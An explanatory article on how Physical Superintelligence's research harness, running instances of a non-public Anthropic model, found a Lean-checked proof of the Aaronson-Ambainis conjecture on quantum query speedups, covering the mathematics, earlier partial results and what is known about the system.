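# How Physical Superintelligence's AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

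## What does the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture say?

On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials that implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random inputs. The conjecture had been open since 2008. Instances of a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic found the proof while working inside a research system that PSI's David Turturean built. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem.

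A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of many states at once. For some problems this gives it an enormous advantage over an ordinary, or classical, computer. The best-known example, which opens Physical Superintelligence's announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring large numbers. Shor's method turns factoring into finding the period of a repeating sequence, which a quantum computer can do very fast. Most of the large quantum speedups found since also depend on some rare pattern in the input. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) asked whether that dependence is unavoidable. Their conjecture implies that it is unavoidable for yes-or-no questions, if we measure an algorithm by how often it looks at its input.

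### Queries and acceptance probabilities

A query is one look at the input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, pictures the input as a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box. A quantum query can act on many boxes in superposition, but it does not reveal all their contents. The algorithm has to combine the effects of its queries so that a final measurement gives useful information. An algorithm's complexity in this model is the number of queries it makes, regardless of how much it computes between them.

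How much the quantum version helps depends on the problem. To find out whether any of N boxes holds a 1, a classical algorithm needs on the order of N queries. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs about √N, and no quantum algorithm can do substantially better, so the gap is quadratic. Exponential gaps can appear when the input comes with a promise, meaning a guarantee that it has a certain structure. In Simon's problem, the boxes spell out the values of a function with a hidden period. A quantum algorithm finds the period with about log N queries, while a classical one needs around √N. Only a tiny fraction of all possible bit strings satisfy such a promise.

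The exponential gap vanishes when there is no promise. Beals, Buhrman and colleagues proved in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* that if a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question reliably on every possible input with T queries, then some classical algorithm answers it with on the order of T⁶ queries. They did this mainly by translating quantum algorithms into polynomials, and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture relies on the same translation.

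At any moment, the state of a quantum algorithm is a list of complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each configuration of its qubits. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of measuring that configuration. Before the first query, the amplitudes do not depend on the input. If two configurations both point to position i and differ only in one answer bit, the query swaps their amplitudes α and β when the input bit xᵢ is 1 and leaves them unchanged when it is 0. The new amplitudes are therefore (1 − xᵢ)α + xᵢβ and xᵢα + (1 − xᵢ)β, which are polynomials of degree at most 1 in the input bits. The operations between queries only mix amplitudes with fixed weights, which cannot raise the degree. Each further query raises it by at most 1, so after T queries every amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most T. The probability that the algorithm answers yes, called its acceptance probability,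 is a sum of squared sizes of amplitudes, so it has degree at most 2T.

For example, one quantum query is enough to decide whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, differ. In the standard algorithm, the amplitude of the answer "different" is x₂ − x₁, which has degree 1. The probability of that answer is the amplitude squared, which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ because a bit equals its own square. This polynomial has degree 2 and equals 1 exactly when the bits differ.

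Every T-query quantum algorithm thus yields a polynomial of degree at most 2T, meaning that each term involves at most 2T input bits. The polynomial is bounded because its values are probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. It may still depend on every bit of the input, even if there are a trillion of them. To simulate the quantum algorithm, a classical algorithm has to predict the polynomial's value after reading only a few of those bits.

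### Variance, influence and the conjecture

The conjecture uses two averages over all possible inputs. The variance of a polynomial is its average squared distance from its mean, so a polynomial with variance near 0 is almost constant. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every bounded, low-degree polynomial that is not almost constant has a variable with large influence. More precisely, they conjectured that there is a constant c > 0 such that every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance v has a variable with influence at least (v/d)^c.

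The statement is hard to prove because this bound does not depend on the number of variables, n. A bound that does depend on n is easy to prove, because the influences always add up to at least 4v, so at least one variable must have influence at least 4v/n. But the inputs that matter in quantum computing can be exponentially long, and a guarantee that shrinks like 1/n is useless for them.

The conjecture needs both of its hypotheses, low degree and bounded values. The majority function on an odd number n of bits, which is 1 when more than half of them are 1, has variance 1/4 however large n is. A bit changes the result only when the others split evenly, so every influence shrinks like 1/√n. This does not contradict the conjecture, because the degree of majority grows with n. Adding up n bits, subtracting n/2 and dividing by √n gives a polynomial with degree 1 and variance 1/4, in which every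 variable has influence only 1/n. This does not contradict the conjecture either, because the polynomial's values go as high as √n/2, outside the allowed range.

PSI's announcement illustrates the definitions with a polynomial of degree 2 on four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 3 always changes it by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes the value only when bit 2 is 1, which happens on half the inputs. The change is then 0.2, so bit 1's influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Bit 2 has the same influence for the same reason. The mean of f is 0.45 and its variance is 0.0725.

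Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proves the conjecture with exponent 7: some variable has influence at least (v/d)⁷. For the example this guarantees about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, some three billion times less than the 0.25 that bit 4 actually has. The exponent 7 is partly a matter of tidiness, since it absorbs a small constant. The sharper form of the bound is roughly 0.0025 · v^(5/2)/d⁶, which comes to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ here and is still too low by a factor of more than four million. (Turturean's main theorem is for values from −1 to 1 and takes a quarter of the squared change as the influence. The figures here follow the original convention of Aaronson and Ambainis.)

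The theorem is therefore no help on four bits, but it becomes useful when the number of variables is large. A polynomial with the same degree and variance on a trillion bits must also have a variable with influence at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, while the easy bound 4v/n guarantees only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The easy bound keeps falling as the number of variables grows further, while the theorem's bound stays the same.

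### From an influential variable to a classical simulation

Influential variables matter because of a simple classical algorithm that Aaronson and Ambainis analysed in their original paper. The algorithm is given the quantum algorithm it has to imitate, and therefore the polynomial, but not the input. Its estimate of the acceptance probability may be off by up to ε, and it may fail altogether on up to a fraction δ of inputs. It runs in a loop.

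1. Compute the variance of the current polynomial over all settings of the unread bits. If this is at most ε²δ/2, output the polynomial's mean and stop.
2. Otherwise pick a variable with the influence that the conjecture guarantees, and query that bit.
3. Put the answer into the polynomial, which now has one variable fewer, and go back to the start.

In PSI's example, the procedure would query bit 4 first. If the answer is 0, the remaining polynomial is 0.1 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. If it is 1, the constant is 0.6 instead of 0.1. Either way, the variance falls from 0.0725 to 0.01. If the tolerances are loose enough for the algorithm to stop there, it outputs the mean of the remaining polynomial, 0.2 or 0.7, which is off by at most 0.2 on any input.

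The output is usually right because of the stopping rule. When the variance is at most ε²δ/2, the polynomial differs from its mean by more than ε on at most a δ/2 fraction of the remaining inputs.

The conjecture is used to show that the loop stops soon. The influences of all the variables in a bounded polynomial add up to at most its degree, so the total starts at 2T or less. Querying a bit removes that bit's influence from the total. The influences of the other bits may go up or down with the answer, but averaged over the two possible answers they stay the same. (In the example, the total is 0.30 before the query and 0.05 after it.) The total can never be negative, so if every query removes at least some fixed amount w, the average number of queries is at most 2T/w.

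The conjecture supplies w. Fixing some bits of a bounded polynomial leaves a bounded polynomial of no higher degree, so the guarantee applies afresh at every round. As long as the loop is running, the variance exceeds ε²δ/2 and the degree is at most 2T, so with Turturean's exponent w is (ε²δ/4T)⁷. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k), the loop has stopped within 4T/(δw) queries on all but a fraction δ/2 of inputs. Written out, that is

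(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸

classical queries. The two sources of failure together account for at most a fraction δ.

The count is polynomial in the number of quantum queries, T, as Aaronson and Ambainis had predicted, but it is huge. For a quantum algorithm that makes ten queries, the formula gives about 6.6 × 10³⁴ classical queries for an estimate within 0.1 on 90 percent of inputs. The bound is informative only for inputs longer than that, since the classical algorithm could read any shorter input in full. Such lengths are less absurd than they sound, because the input in this field is often the complete table of values of a function, and 116 qubits are enough to index that many positions. The growth of the count is what matters in theory. Doubling T always multiplies the count by 256. Under an exponential bound, the best previously known for general quantum algorithms, doubling T roughly squares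 the part of the count that depends on T.

Much of the size comes from rounding the exponent up to 7. With the sharper form of the influence bound, the same argument gives about 570,000 · T⁷ ε⁻⁵ δ^(−7/2), or 2 × 10²¹ queries in the example. Four days after the announcement, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, 2026) used one inequality from Turturean's proof to lower the count to the order of T⁶/(εδ)². Their bound is for an equivalent version of the problem, in which δ is the fraction of all strings that satisfy the promise and ε is the fraction of those on which the classical algorithm may err. With T = 10 and both fractions at 0.1, this is 10¹⁰ times an unspecified constant. *A sensitivity-constrained polynomial method for DQC1 query complexity* (2026) obtains even stronger guarantees, without looking for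 influential variables, for a restricted kind of quantum computer in which only one qubit starts in a known state.

### Why "most inputs" and why "structure"

In the version with a promise, if a quantum algorithm solves a yes-or-no problem with few queries, and a constant fraction of all strings satisfy the promise, then a classical algorithm can solve the problem on most of those strings with polynomially more queries. An exponential quantum advantage on typical inputs therefore requires "structure", which here means a promise that almost no random string satisfies.

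The conjecture is limited to "most" inputs because the claim would be false for all inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis describe a problem with an exponential gap between quantum and classical algorithms: decide whether a string is a valid input to Simon's problem or is far from all such inputs. Nearly every string meets one of these two conditions. A quantum algorithm needs about log N queries, while a classical algorithm that must work on every allowed string needs about √N. But a classical algorithm that always answers "far", without making any queries, is right on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs, so the quantum speedup exists only on those rare inputs.

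The theorem also bears on whether quantum computers beat classical ones relative to a random oracle, a question Lance Fortnow and John Rogers raised in 1998. An oracle is a black box that complexity theorists often give to both machines when comparing them, and a random oracle's answers come from coin flips. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that, if their conjecture held, any proof of a quantum advantage on typical problem instances in this setting would also have to separate P from P^#P, two standard complexity classes defined without an oracle. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) recall a stronger result from their own earlier work, that such a proof would have to show that quantum computers outperform classical ones without any oracle (in a technical variant that allows promises). Both results depended on the conjecture and now hold outright.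 The random-oracle question is still formally open, but a clever choice of oracle problem alone cannot settle it in favour of quantum computers on typical instances.

### What the theorem leaves alone

The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, for two reasons. First, the algorithm's core step finds the period of a sequence that is periodic by construction, so its input is nothing like a random string. Second, the theorem concerns the number of queries, while the quantum advantage in factoring is in time. As Beals and colleagues pointed out, any algorithm that factors an N-bit number can read the whole number with about N queries. The best known classical methods then take a number of steps that grows exponentially in some power of N, while Shor's takes roughly N².

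The classical simulation can be extremely slow. Finding an influential variable means computing averages over all settings of what may be exponentially many bits, and the query model does not count this computation. In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure*, Yamakawa and Zhandry (2022) give the extreme example of a quantum algorithm that ignores its input and factors a number. A classical simulator would need no queries, but it would presumably take a very long time.

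Yamakawa and Zhandry's main result shows that the conjecture's limit on quantum speedups also can't be extended from yes-or-no questions to search problems, where the task is to produce a solution and many different ones may be acceptable. Their problem uses an error-correcting code, which is a fixed set of permitted words over a very large alphabet, and a random function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each symbol. The task is to find a permitted word whose symbols are all assigned 0. A classical algorithm that has looked up polynomially many symbols can assemble relatively few permitted words from them, and each has only a tiny chance of being a solution, so the algorithm almost certainly fails. A quantum algorithm can prepare a superposition of all the solutions and measure it to get one at random, which gives an exponential speedup even though the input is completely random.

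This quantum algorithm is consistent with the conjecture because it returns a different solution each time instead of computing a function. If it always returned the same solution, each bit of that solution would be the answer to a yes-or-no question. A classical algorithm could then work out those answers one by one on most inputs, and the search problem would be classically easy. Yamakawa and Zhandry used this reasoning to build a protocol in which a classical checker can be sure that an untrusted quantum device is producing random bits. They had to assume the simulation statement, which has been a theorem since November. Relative to a random oracle, the protocol therefore no longer rests on an unproved conjecture about queries.

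Quantum supremacy is the ability of a quantum computer to do something that classical computers cannot. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the theorem excludes one type of supremacy, for yes-or-no problems relative to random oracles, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. He added that it has no effect on Shor's algorithm, or on the simulation of physics and chemistry, which generally does not involve an oracle. He was responding to the claim that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", which Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had posted to his 137,000 followers on X.

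## What had earlier researchers left for the system to find?

Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for about eighteen years before the proof appeared. Aaronson recalls Fourier analysts and graduate students who built research programmes around it. In a 2019 post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he says he got Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on it. By 2026, researchers had proved a much weaker bound than the conjectured one for all bounded polynomials, and the full conjecture for some special kinds. They had also published several of the tools that the proof uses, mostly for other purposes.

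### Bounds that shrink exponentially with the degree

The first general bound follows from a theorem that predates the paper stating the conjecture. In 2007, Irit Dinur, Ehud Friedgut, Guy Kindler and Ryan O'Donnell proved that every bounded polynomial of degree d is close to one whose number of variables is exponential in d but independent of n, the total number of variables. Aaronson and Ambainis observed that this implies some variable has influence at least v³/2^(O(d)), where v is the variance and O(d) stands for at most a constant times d. Andreas Defant, Mieczysław Mastyło and Antonio Pérez later derived an explicit version, v²/(d⁴e^(4d)), for polynomials with values from −1 to 1.

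These bounds do not depend on the length of the input, but they shrink rapidly as the degree grows. A quantum algorithm with ten queries gives a polynomial of degree up to 20. If the variance is 1/4, the older explicit bound guarantees an influence of about 7 × 10⁻⁴², while Turturean's theorem guarantees about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each further quantum query shrinks the older bound by another factor of more than 3,000, so the classical simulation built on it needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of quantum queries.

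*Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody could improve on this. All the known proofs relied on the hypercontractive inequality, which limits how much rare large values can dominate a low-degree polynomial. Under this inequality, the polynomial's average fourth power is at most the square of its average square, times a factor exponential in the degree. That factor is unavoidable, as the product of d bits shows. The product is 1 on a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs and 0 elsewhere, so its average square and average fourth power are both 2^(−d), and the average fourth power is 2^d times the square of the average square. A proof of the conjecture had to avoid the inequality or use it more sparingly.

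### Polynomials that only take the values 0 and 1

Earlier researchers had already proved the conjecture for polynomials whose only values are 0 and 1, which represent yes-or-no functions. The proof combines two results about decision trees, which are classical query algorithms drawn as trees. Each node specifies a bit to read, and the bit's value determines the next node. The depth of a tree is the largest number of bits it reads on any input. In 2005, O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio proved the OSSS inequality, named after their initials. It implies that a yes-or-no function with variance v and a decision tree of depth D has a variable with influence at least 4v/D. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had shown that a yes-or-no function of degree d has a decision tree whose depth is at most polynomial in d. Combining the OSSS inequality with later improvements to this depth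 bound shows that some variable has influence at least of order v/d³.

The argument fails for quantum algorithms because their acceptance probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. The same difficulty arises even for a simple classical algorithm that picks a random position, reads that bit and outputs it. Its acceptance probability is the fraction of 1s in the input, which is a polynomial of degree 1 and is close to 1/2 on almost every long input. Rounding it to 0 or 1 produces the majority function, whose degree grows with n, so the rounded function lacks the low degree that Nisan and Szegedy's theorem requires.

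Several groups proved the full conjecture for restricted families of polynomials. Ashley Montanaro did so for multilinear forms (polynomials in which each term takes one variable from each of several blocks) when all the coefficients have the same size. Nikhil Bansal, Makrand Sinha and Ronald de Wolf handled "completely bounded" multilinear forms, which include the acceptance probabilities of algorithms for k-fold Forrelation, a well-known problem with a large quantum advantage. In 2026 Paata Ivanisvili proved the case in which all the Fourier coefficients of the same degree have equal size. Other researchers restricted the algorithm instead. In August 2026 Blanc and colleagues simulated quantum algorithms that make their queries in a few parallel rounds, using a number of classical queries that is polynomial for any fixed number of rounds. They tracked how much of its querying an algorithm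 devotes to each position, rather than looking for influential variables. Qipeng Liu and Saachi Mutreja independently obtained similar results. Until then the simulation statement had been open even for a single round, which is all that Simon's algorithm needs.

### The proof that failed in 2019

In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the whole conjecture in a 19-page paper, *Quantum speedups need structure*. Aaronson read the whole paper and summarised the argument. Keller and Klein first set randomly chosen bits to random values, which weakens the high-degree part of the polynomial. Among the remaining variables, they look for a small coalition, meaning a group that can be fixed to values that substantially shift the polynomial's average. They then repeat the search on smaller and smaller subproblems.

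To show that the search ends, they track the polynomial's block sensitivity, which measures how much its value at an input can change when separate groups of bits flip. Each new coalition lowers an overall measure of this sensitivity, and this can happen only about d² times before the polynomial is nearly constant. This gives a decision tree whose depth is polynomial in d and log n. The number of variables the polynomial essentially depends on is at most exponential in d, so log n can be replaced by a multiple of d. The classical simulation would have needed on the order of T¹⁸ queries.

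Aaronson expected the proof to be correct. But Ivanisvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, and Keller and Klein had withdrawn the paper by early December. Nobody published a repair, and the 2026 proof uses a different approach.

### Certificates, ordinary and fractional

That route starts from certificates. A certificate for a yes-or-no function at a given input is a set of bits whose values determine the answer regardless of the other bits. Any set of bit flips that changes the answer must therefore include at least one bit of the certificate. For example, if the function is the majority of three bits and the input is 111, any two bits form a certificate because two 1s already make a majority, but a single bit does not.

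A fractional certificate relaxes this by spreading weight over the bits. The weights are non-negative, and every set of flips that changes the answer must have total weight at least 1. The certificate's size is the sum of its weights. At 111, changing the majority takes at least two flips, so a weight of 1/2 on each bit is enough, and the size is 3/2 instead of 2. With 101 bits, all equal to 1, an ordinary certificate needs 51 bits, while a fractional one with weight 1/51 on every bit has size just under 2. But the reduction depends on the input. If the vote is 51 to 50, flipping any one of the 51 majority bits changes the answer, so each needs weight 1 and the size is 51.

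Avishay Tal introduced fractional certificates in 2013, as did Justin Gilmer, Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan independently. The idea extends to polynomials with values between 0 and 1. Each bit of an input then gets a weight, and flipping any set of bits must change the polynomial's value by no more than the set's total weight. Turturean calls such a list of weights a row.

The four-bit polynomial from PSI's announcement, 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, shows how this works. At 1111, flipping bit 1 or bit 2 lowers the value by 0.2, so both need weight 0.2. Bit 3 needs 0.1 and bit 4 needs 0.5, so the total weight is 1. At 0000, flipping bit 1 or bit 2 alone changes nothing, and flipping both raises the value by 0.2, so a weight of 0.1 on each is enough and the total falls to 0.8. For the polynomial that gives the fraction of 1s in an n-bit input, a weight of 1/n on each bit works at every input,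 so the total is 1 for any n.

### Lovett and Zhang's plan

In 2023 Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed using fractional certificates to prove the conjecture. They used a slightly weaker kind, in which only flips that change the polynomial's value by at least ε have to weigh at least 1. They proved that every bounded polynomial of degree d has such a certificate at every input, with total weight at most on the order of d⁸ log¹⁶(n)/ε⁴.

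They used geometry to get from certificates to influence. Each input is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. The convex hull of a set Y of corners consists of all weighted averages of those corners, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose an input x has a fractional certificate whose weights add up to K, and every y in Y differs from x on bits of total weight at least 1. Averaging preserves this bound, so for any point in the convex hull, the differences from x, each multiplied by the weight of its bit, also add up to at least 1. Since the weights add up to only K, the point must differ from x by at least 1/K in some coordinate.

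So if x has a certificate with a small total weight, x is far from the hull of Y. For yes-or-no functions, Blanc and colleagues note in their exposition of the new proof, the distance is exactly 1 divided by the smallest possible total weight. For example, the majority of three bits is 0 on the inputs 100, 010 and 001, whose average has 1/3 in every coordinate. That average is at distance 2/3 from 111, and the smallest total weight of a certificate for 111 is 3/2.

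Lovett and Zhang conjectured that if neither of two sets X and Y has an influential variable, some point of X must be close to the hull of Y. Michel Talagrand had proved an inequality of this kind for ordinary Euclidean distance. To apply their conjecture, Lovett and Zhang would take X to be the inputs where the polynomial is clearly above some level, and Y to be those where it is clearly below. Small certificates ensure that every point of X is far from the hull of Y. The conjecture would then imply that X or Y has an influential variable, from which they could derive one for the polynomial.

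### Why the geometric conjecture is false

Turturean shows that this inequality is false as stated. The counterexample is the tribes function, which divides the bits into 2^w groups, or tribes, of w bits each and outputs yes if at least one tribe is all 1s. For w = 10, there are 1,024 tribes and 10,240 bits, and the output is yes on about 63 percent of inputs.

Every yes-input has a short certificate, the ten bits of a unanimous tribe, and lies at distance exactly 1/10 from the hull of the no-inputs. But each bit has little influence, because it can change the answer only if the other nine members of its tribe are all 1 and no other tribe is unanimous, which happens on about 0.07 percent of inputs. Doubling the tribe size w to 20 only halves the distance, to 1/20, while the influence of each bit drops to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. For large w, the yes-inputs are therefore much too far from the hull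 of the no-inputs for a function with such tiny influences.

At a no-input, by contrast, every tribe contains at least one 0, and turning all of a tribe's 0s into 1s changes the answer. A fractional certificate must give each of these 1,024 sets of flips a total weight of at least 1, and the sets do not overlap, so its total weight is at least 1,024. Lovett and Zhang's inequality does not reflect this, because it measures distance from one side only. The counterexample doesn't rule out their inequality for the sets that come from low-degree polynomials, but it suggests that a correct general statement has to count the certificates on both sides.

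### Two other ingredients

Meanwhile, Agarwal and Ben-David had proved a much smaller bound on certificate size, in a paper about a different question in quantum complexity. They showed that every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate of size at most (π²/4)d² at every input. The bound no longer depends on n, and it holds for the stronger kind of certificate, which limits all changes in value and not only those above some ε. For a ten-query quantum algorithm, the size is below 1,000, even if the input has a trillion bits.

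The other ingredient came from probability theory. In 2000 David Reimer proved a conjecture of van den Berg and Kesten about the chance that two events happen for separate reasons, meaning with certificates that share no bits. His main tool was the Butterfly Lemma. The version relevant here applies to any set A of inputs and any choice of a "wing" for each input in A, which is a set of bits that can be flipped there in any combination without leaving A. The lemma says that each input in A can be assigned an input in A that differs from it in every bit of its wing, with no input assigned twice.

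The difficulty is keeping two inputs from being sent to the same place. Suppose A consists of the inputs 11, 10 and 01, and the wings are bit 1 at 11, bit 2 at 10 and bit 1 at 01. Flipping only the wings sends both 10 and 01 to 11. The rearrangement 11 → 01, 10 → 11, 01 → 10 avoids this by also flipping bit 2 of 01.

Wings and certificates describe the same thing, since the bits outside a certificate can be flipped freely without changing the answer. Jeff Kahn, Saks and Clifford Smyth used this and Reimer's lemma to prove an inequality about pairs of inputs. It concerns two sets of inputs, X and Y, with an ordinary certificate of membership chosen for each element of each set. Two certificates are compatible if some input satisfies both. If x and y are drawn independently at random, the probability that x is in X, y is in Y and their certificates are compatible is at most the probability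 that a single random input lies in both sets. For example, if X consists of the inputs whose first bit is 1 and Y of those whose second bit is 1, both probabilities are 1/4.

Researchers already knew that Kahn, Saks and Smyth's inequality was related to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The three had used it to explain why it is hard to separate P from NP ∩ coNP, two classical complexity classes, relative to a random oracle. Aaronson called this "precisely analogous" to what the conjecture would explain about quantum computers. But the inequality dealt with ordinary certificates, and low-degree polynomials were only known to have small fractional ones.

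### The missing link

Nobody knew how to prove that a bounded polynomial with small fractional certificates has an influential variable. There was a partial answer for yes-or-no functions. As Blanc and colleagues point out, such a function has a shallow decision tree if its certificates are small at every input, and the OSSS inequality then implies that it has an influential variable.

To use this for a polynomial p, we first have to turn it into a yes-or-no function by asking whether p(x) exceeds some threshold t. The polynomial's certificates still work for the new function if we divide the weights at each input x by |p(x) − t|. But this makes the weights very large when p(x) is close to t. If t is 0.5 and p(x) is 0.501, for example, the weights grow a thousandfold. A few such inputs are enough to make a bound that depends on the largest weights useless, even if the weights are small at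 almost every other input.

The proof therefore needed an inequality that depends on typical costs among both yes-inputs and no-inputs. Blanc and colleagues knew of no proof of such an inequality, even for ordinary certificates.

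## What is known about the system and the model inside it?

Physical Superintelligence, a company founded to do physics, launched publicly on 1 September 2026, nine weeks before it announced the proof. It had $58 million in funding, with Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy Ventures as the lead investor, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Physical Superintelligence Raises $58 Million Seed To Build AI Physics Lab* names the founders as Matt Pines, Alex Klokus and Alexander Wissner-Gross. Wissner-Gross has a doctorate in physics from Harvard, according to his website, *Dr. Alexander D. Wissner-Gross*.

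PSI's core platform is Emmy, a group of "virtual physicists" meant to run simulations, test hypotheses and design physical systems. Pines told Semafor that the company builds in strict verifiers to catch the AI when it is "extremely confident and completely wrong". One early use is to improve the cooling and power supply of data centres before construction, starting with a large site in Texas. PSI is also the founding technical partner of the Fermi Explorer Mission, as Scientific Computing World's *Physical Superintelligence launches AI-native physics lab* reported. Its planners hope to send a probe to Alpha Centauri, which would take some 70,000 years.

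Wissner-Gross explained the thinking behind the company in *Physical Superintelligence*, a post in the newsletter The Innermost Loop. He expects AI to work through mathematics and programming first, then physics, and then fields that depend on physics, such as chemistry and biology. He said the team had nearly 20 people, in Boston and San Francisco. PSI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Wissner-Gross discloses that he sits on its board and has a financial interest in it. Most of what is public about PSI's abilities comes from its founders, but anyone can check the proof.

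PSI has not explained why it picked this problem. A conjecture about polynomials is an unusual choice for such a company, although it bears on quantum computing and mathematics comes first in Wissner-Gross's scheme. Turturean writes only that he "scoped the problem", developed the harness inside the company and ran it on PSI's infrastructure. He is the paper's sole author and lists PSI as his only affiliation. Aaronson says Turturean and Jim Halverson, also of PSI, led the effort.

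PSI's announcement refers to "a research system we developed internally" and does not connect it with Emmy. The two may share software, or Turturean may have built the harness separately. Both rely on strict verification. Lean is a strict verifier of the kind Pines describes, and such verifiers work best in mathematics.

### How a harness works

PSI has not published the design of its harness, so the mechanics have to come from how such systems work in general.

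An instance of a language model produces text using only what the model learned in training and what is in its context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A new instance has no access to other instances' work unless the harness adds it to the context. Several days of work on a hard proof can easily produce more text than one context holds, so the harness must store results elsewhere and control what each instance reads.

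The harness typically starts an instance with a written task, such as proving a particular lemma or finding a counterexample to it. The instance can use tools while it works. For example, if it writes a short program, the harness runs the program and adds the output to the instance's context. When it finishes, the instance writes a report, which the harness saves and can include in the next instance's task. Many instances can run at the same time.

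Such systems can become very large. 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported a demonstration by Anthropic in which its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate instances for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they wrote, tested and reviewed the code of an operating system that runs on a laptop. PSI's run may have been much smaller.

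### What the instances did

In the paper's AI disclosure, Turturean says the instances had four functions: searching for existing ideas, proposing new ones, combining and testing ideas, and supervising the work and communication of other instances. He does not say whether each instance had only one function, so the same instance could have found a lemma, adapted it and tested the result.

An instance that searches the literature has to recognise useful results even when they come from another field and use different vocabulary. It can then pass on the exact statement, with its conditions, so other instances don't need to read the whole paper. In PSI's run, various instances brought in Reimer's inequality, his Butterfly Lemma, and the inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth. Reimer's results come from probability theory and are stated without reference to polynomials or quantum computers.

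It is unclear how the instances found these results. They may have had access to the internet or a collection of papers, or the model may have learned the results in training. Reimer's paper appeared in 2000 and the journal version of Kahn, Saks and Smyth's in 2011, so a model trained in 2026 could easily have learned both. Turturean's timeline also leaves out how the system found Lovett and Zhang's plan and Agarwal and Ben-David's bound on certificates, though he credits both papers with inspiring steps of the proof. The instances may have found them on their own, or he may have mentioned them when he set the task.

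Proposing an idea usually means writing down a statement that would help if true, before anyone knows how to prove it. A harness can run several instances of the model on this step without showing them each other's attempts, which makes a bad first idea less likely to spread to all of them. Some of the main statements in PSI's run came well before their proofs.

The best-documented example of the instances combining ideas is their early goal of finding a version of the inequalities of Reimer and of Kahn, Saks and Smyth that works for fractional certificates. This joined two lines of research that had dealt with different kinds of certificate. Turturean credits the goal to the instances but does not give the prompts, so we can't tell how much his description of the problem pointed them towards it.

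One way to test a proposed inequality about all yes-or-no functions is to have a program try it on every function of four bits, of which there are 65,536. There are about 4.3 billion functions of five bits and about 2 × 10¹⁹ of six, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. This method also misses statements that fail only for large inputs, such as Lovett and Zhang's geometric inequality, which the tribes function contradicts only as the tribes grow. Refuting that inequality requires finding the right family of functions and working out what happens in the limit. The paper contains this counterexample, but the timeline does not cover how or when the system found it.

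One instance of the model can check another's proof for gaps, but it may make the same mistake. Experts also miss errors, as Aaronson did with Keller and Klein's 2019 proof. Lean is more reliable because its kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In PSI's run, Lean accepted the first complete proof and both later improvements.

The fourth function, supervision, becomes more important as the number of instances grows. Some part of the system has to decide which ideas deserve more work, which attempts to abandon, and which instances should receive each new result. If every instance reads everything, their contexts fill up and they tend to pursue the same idea, but if they read too little, they repeat each other's work. A harness can make these choices with fixed rules, such as sending every finished lemma to a checker, or leave them to the model. According to Turturean,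 instances of the model supervised others, so the model made at least some of these choices itself. He does not say how many levels of supervision there were, or whether the supervisors could start new instances on their own.

### Which Anthropic model was it?

Turturean and PSI describe the model only as "a non-public Anthropic model". Aaronson calls it "an internal Claude model", referring to Anthropic's family of models. None of them says which version it is.

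The obvious candidate for the model is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, three days after PSI's announcement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic recommends both for the hardest technical problems. In pre-release testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it no better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks, which would include a proof like this one.

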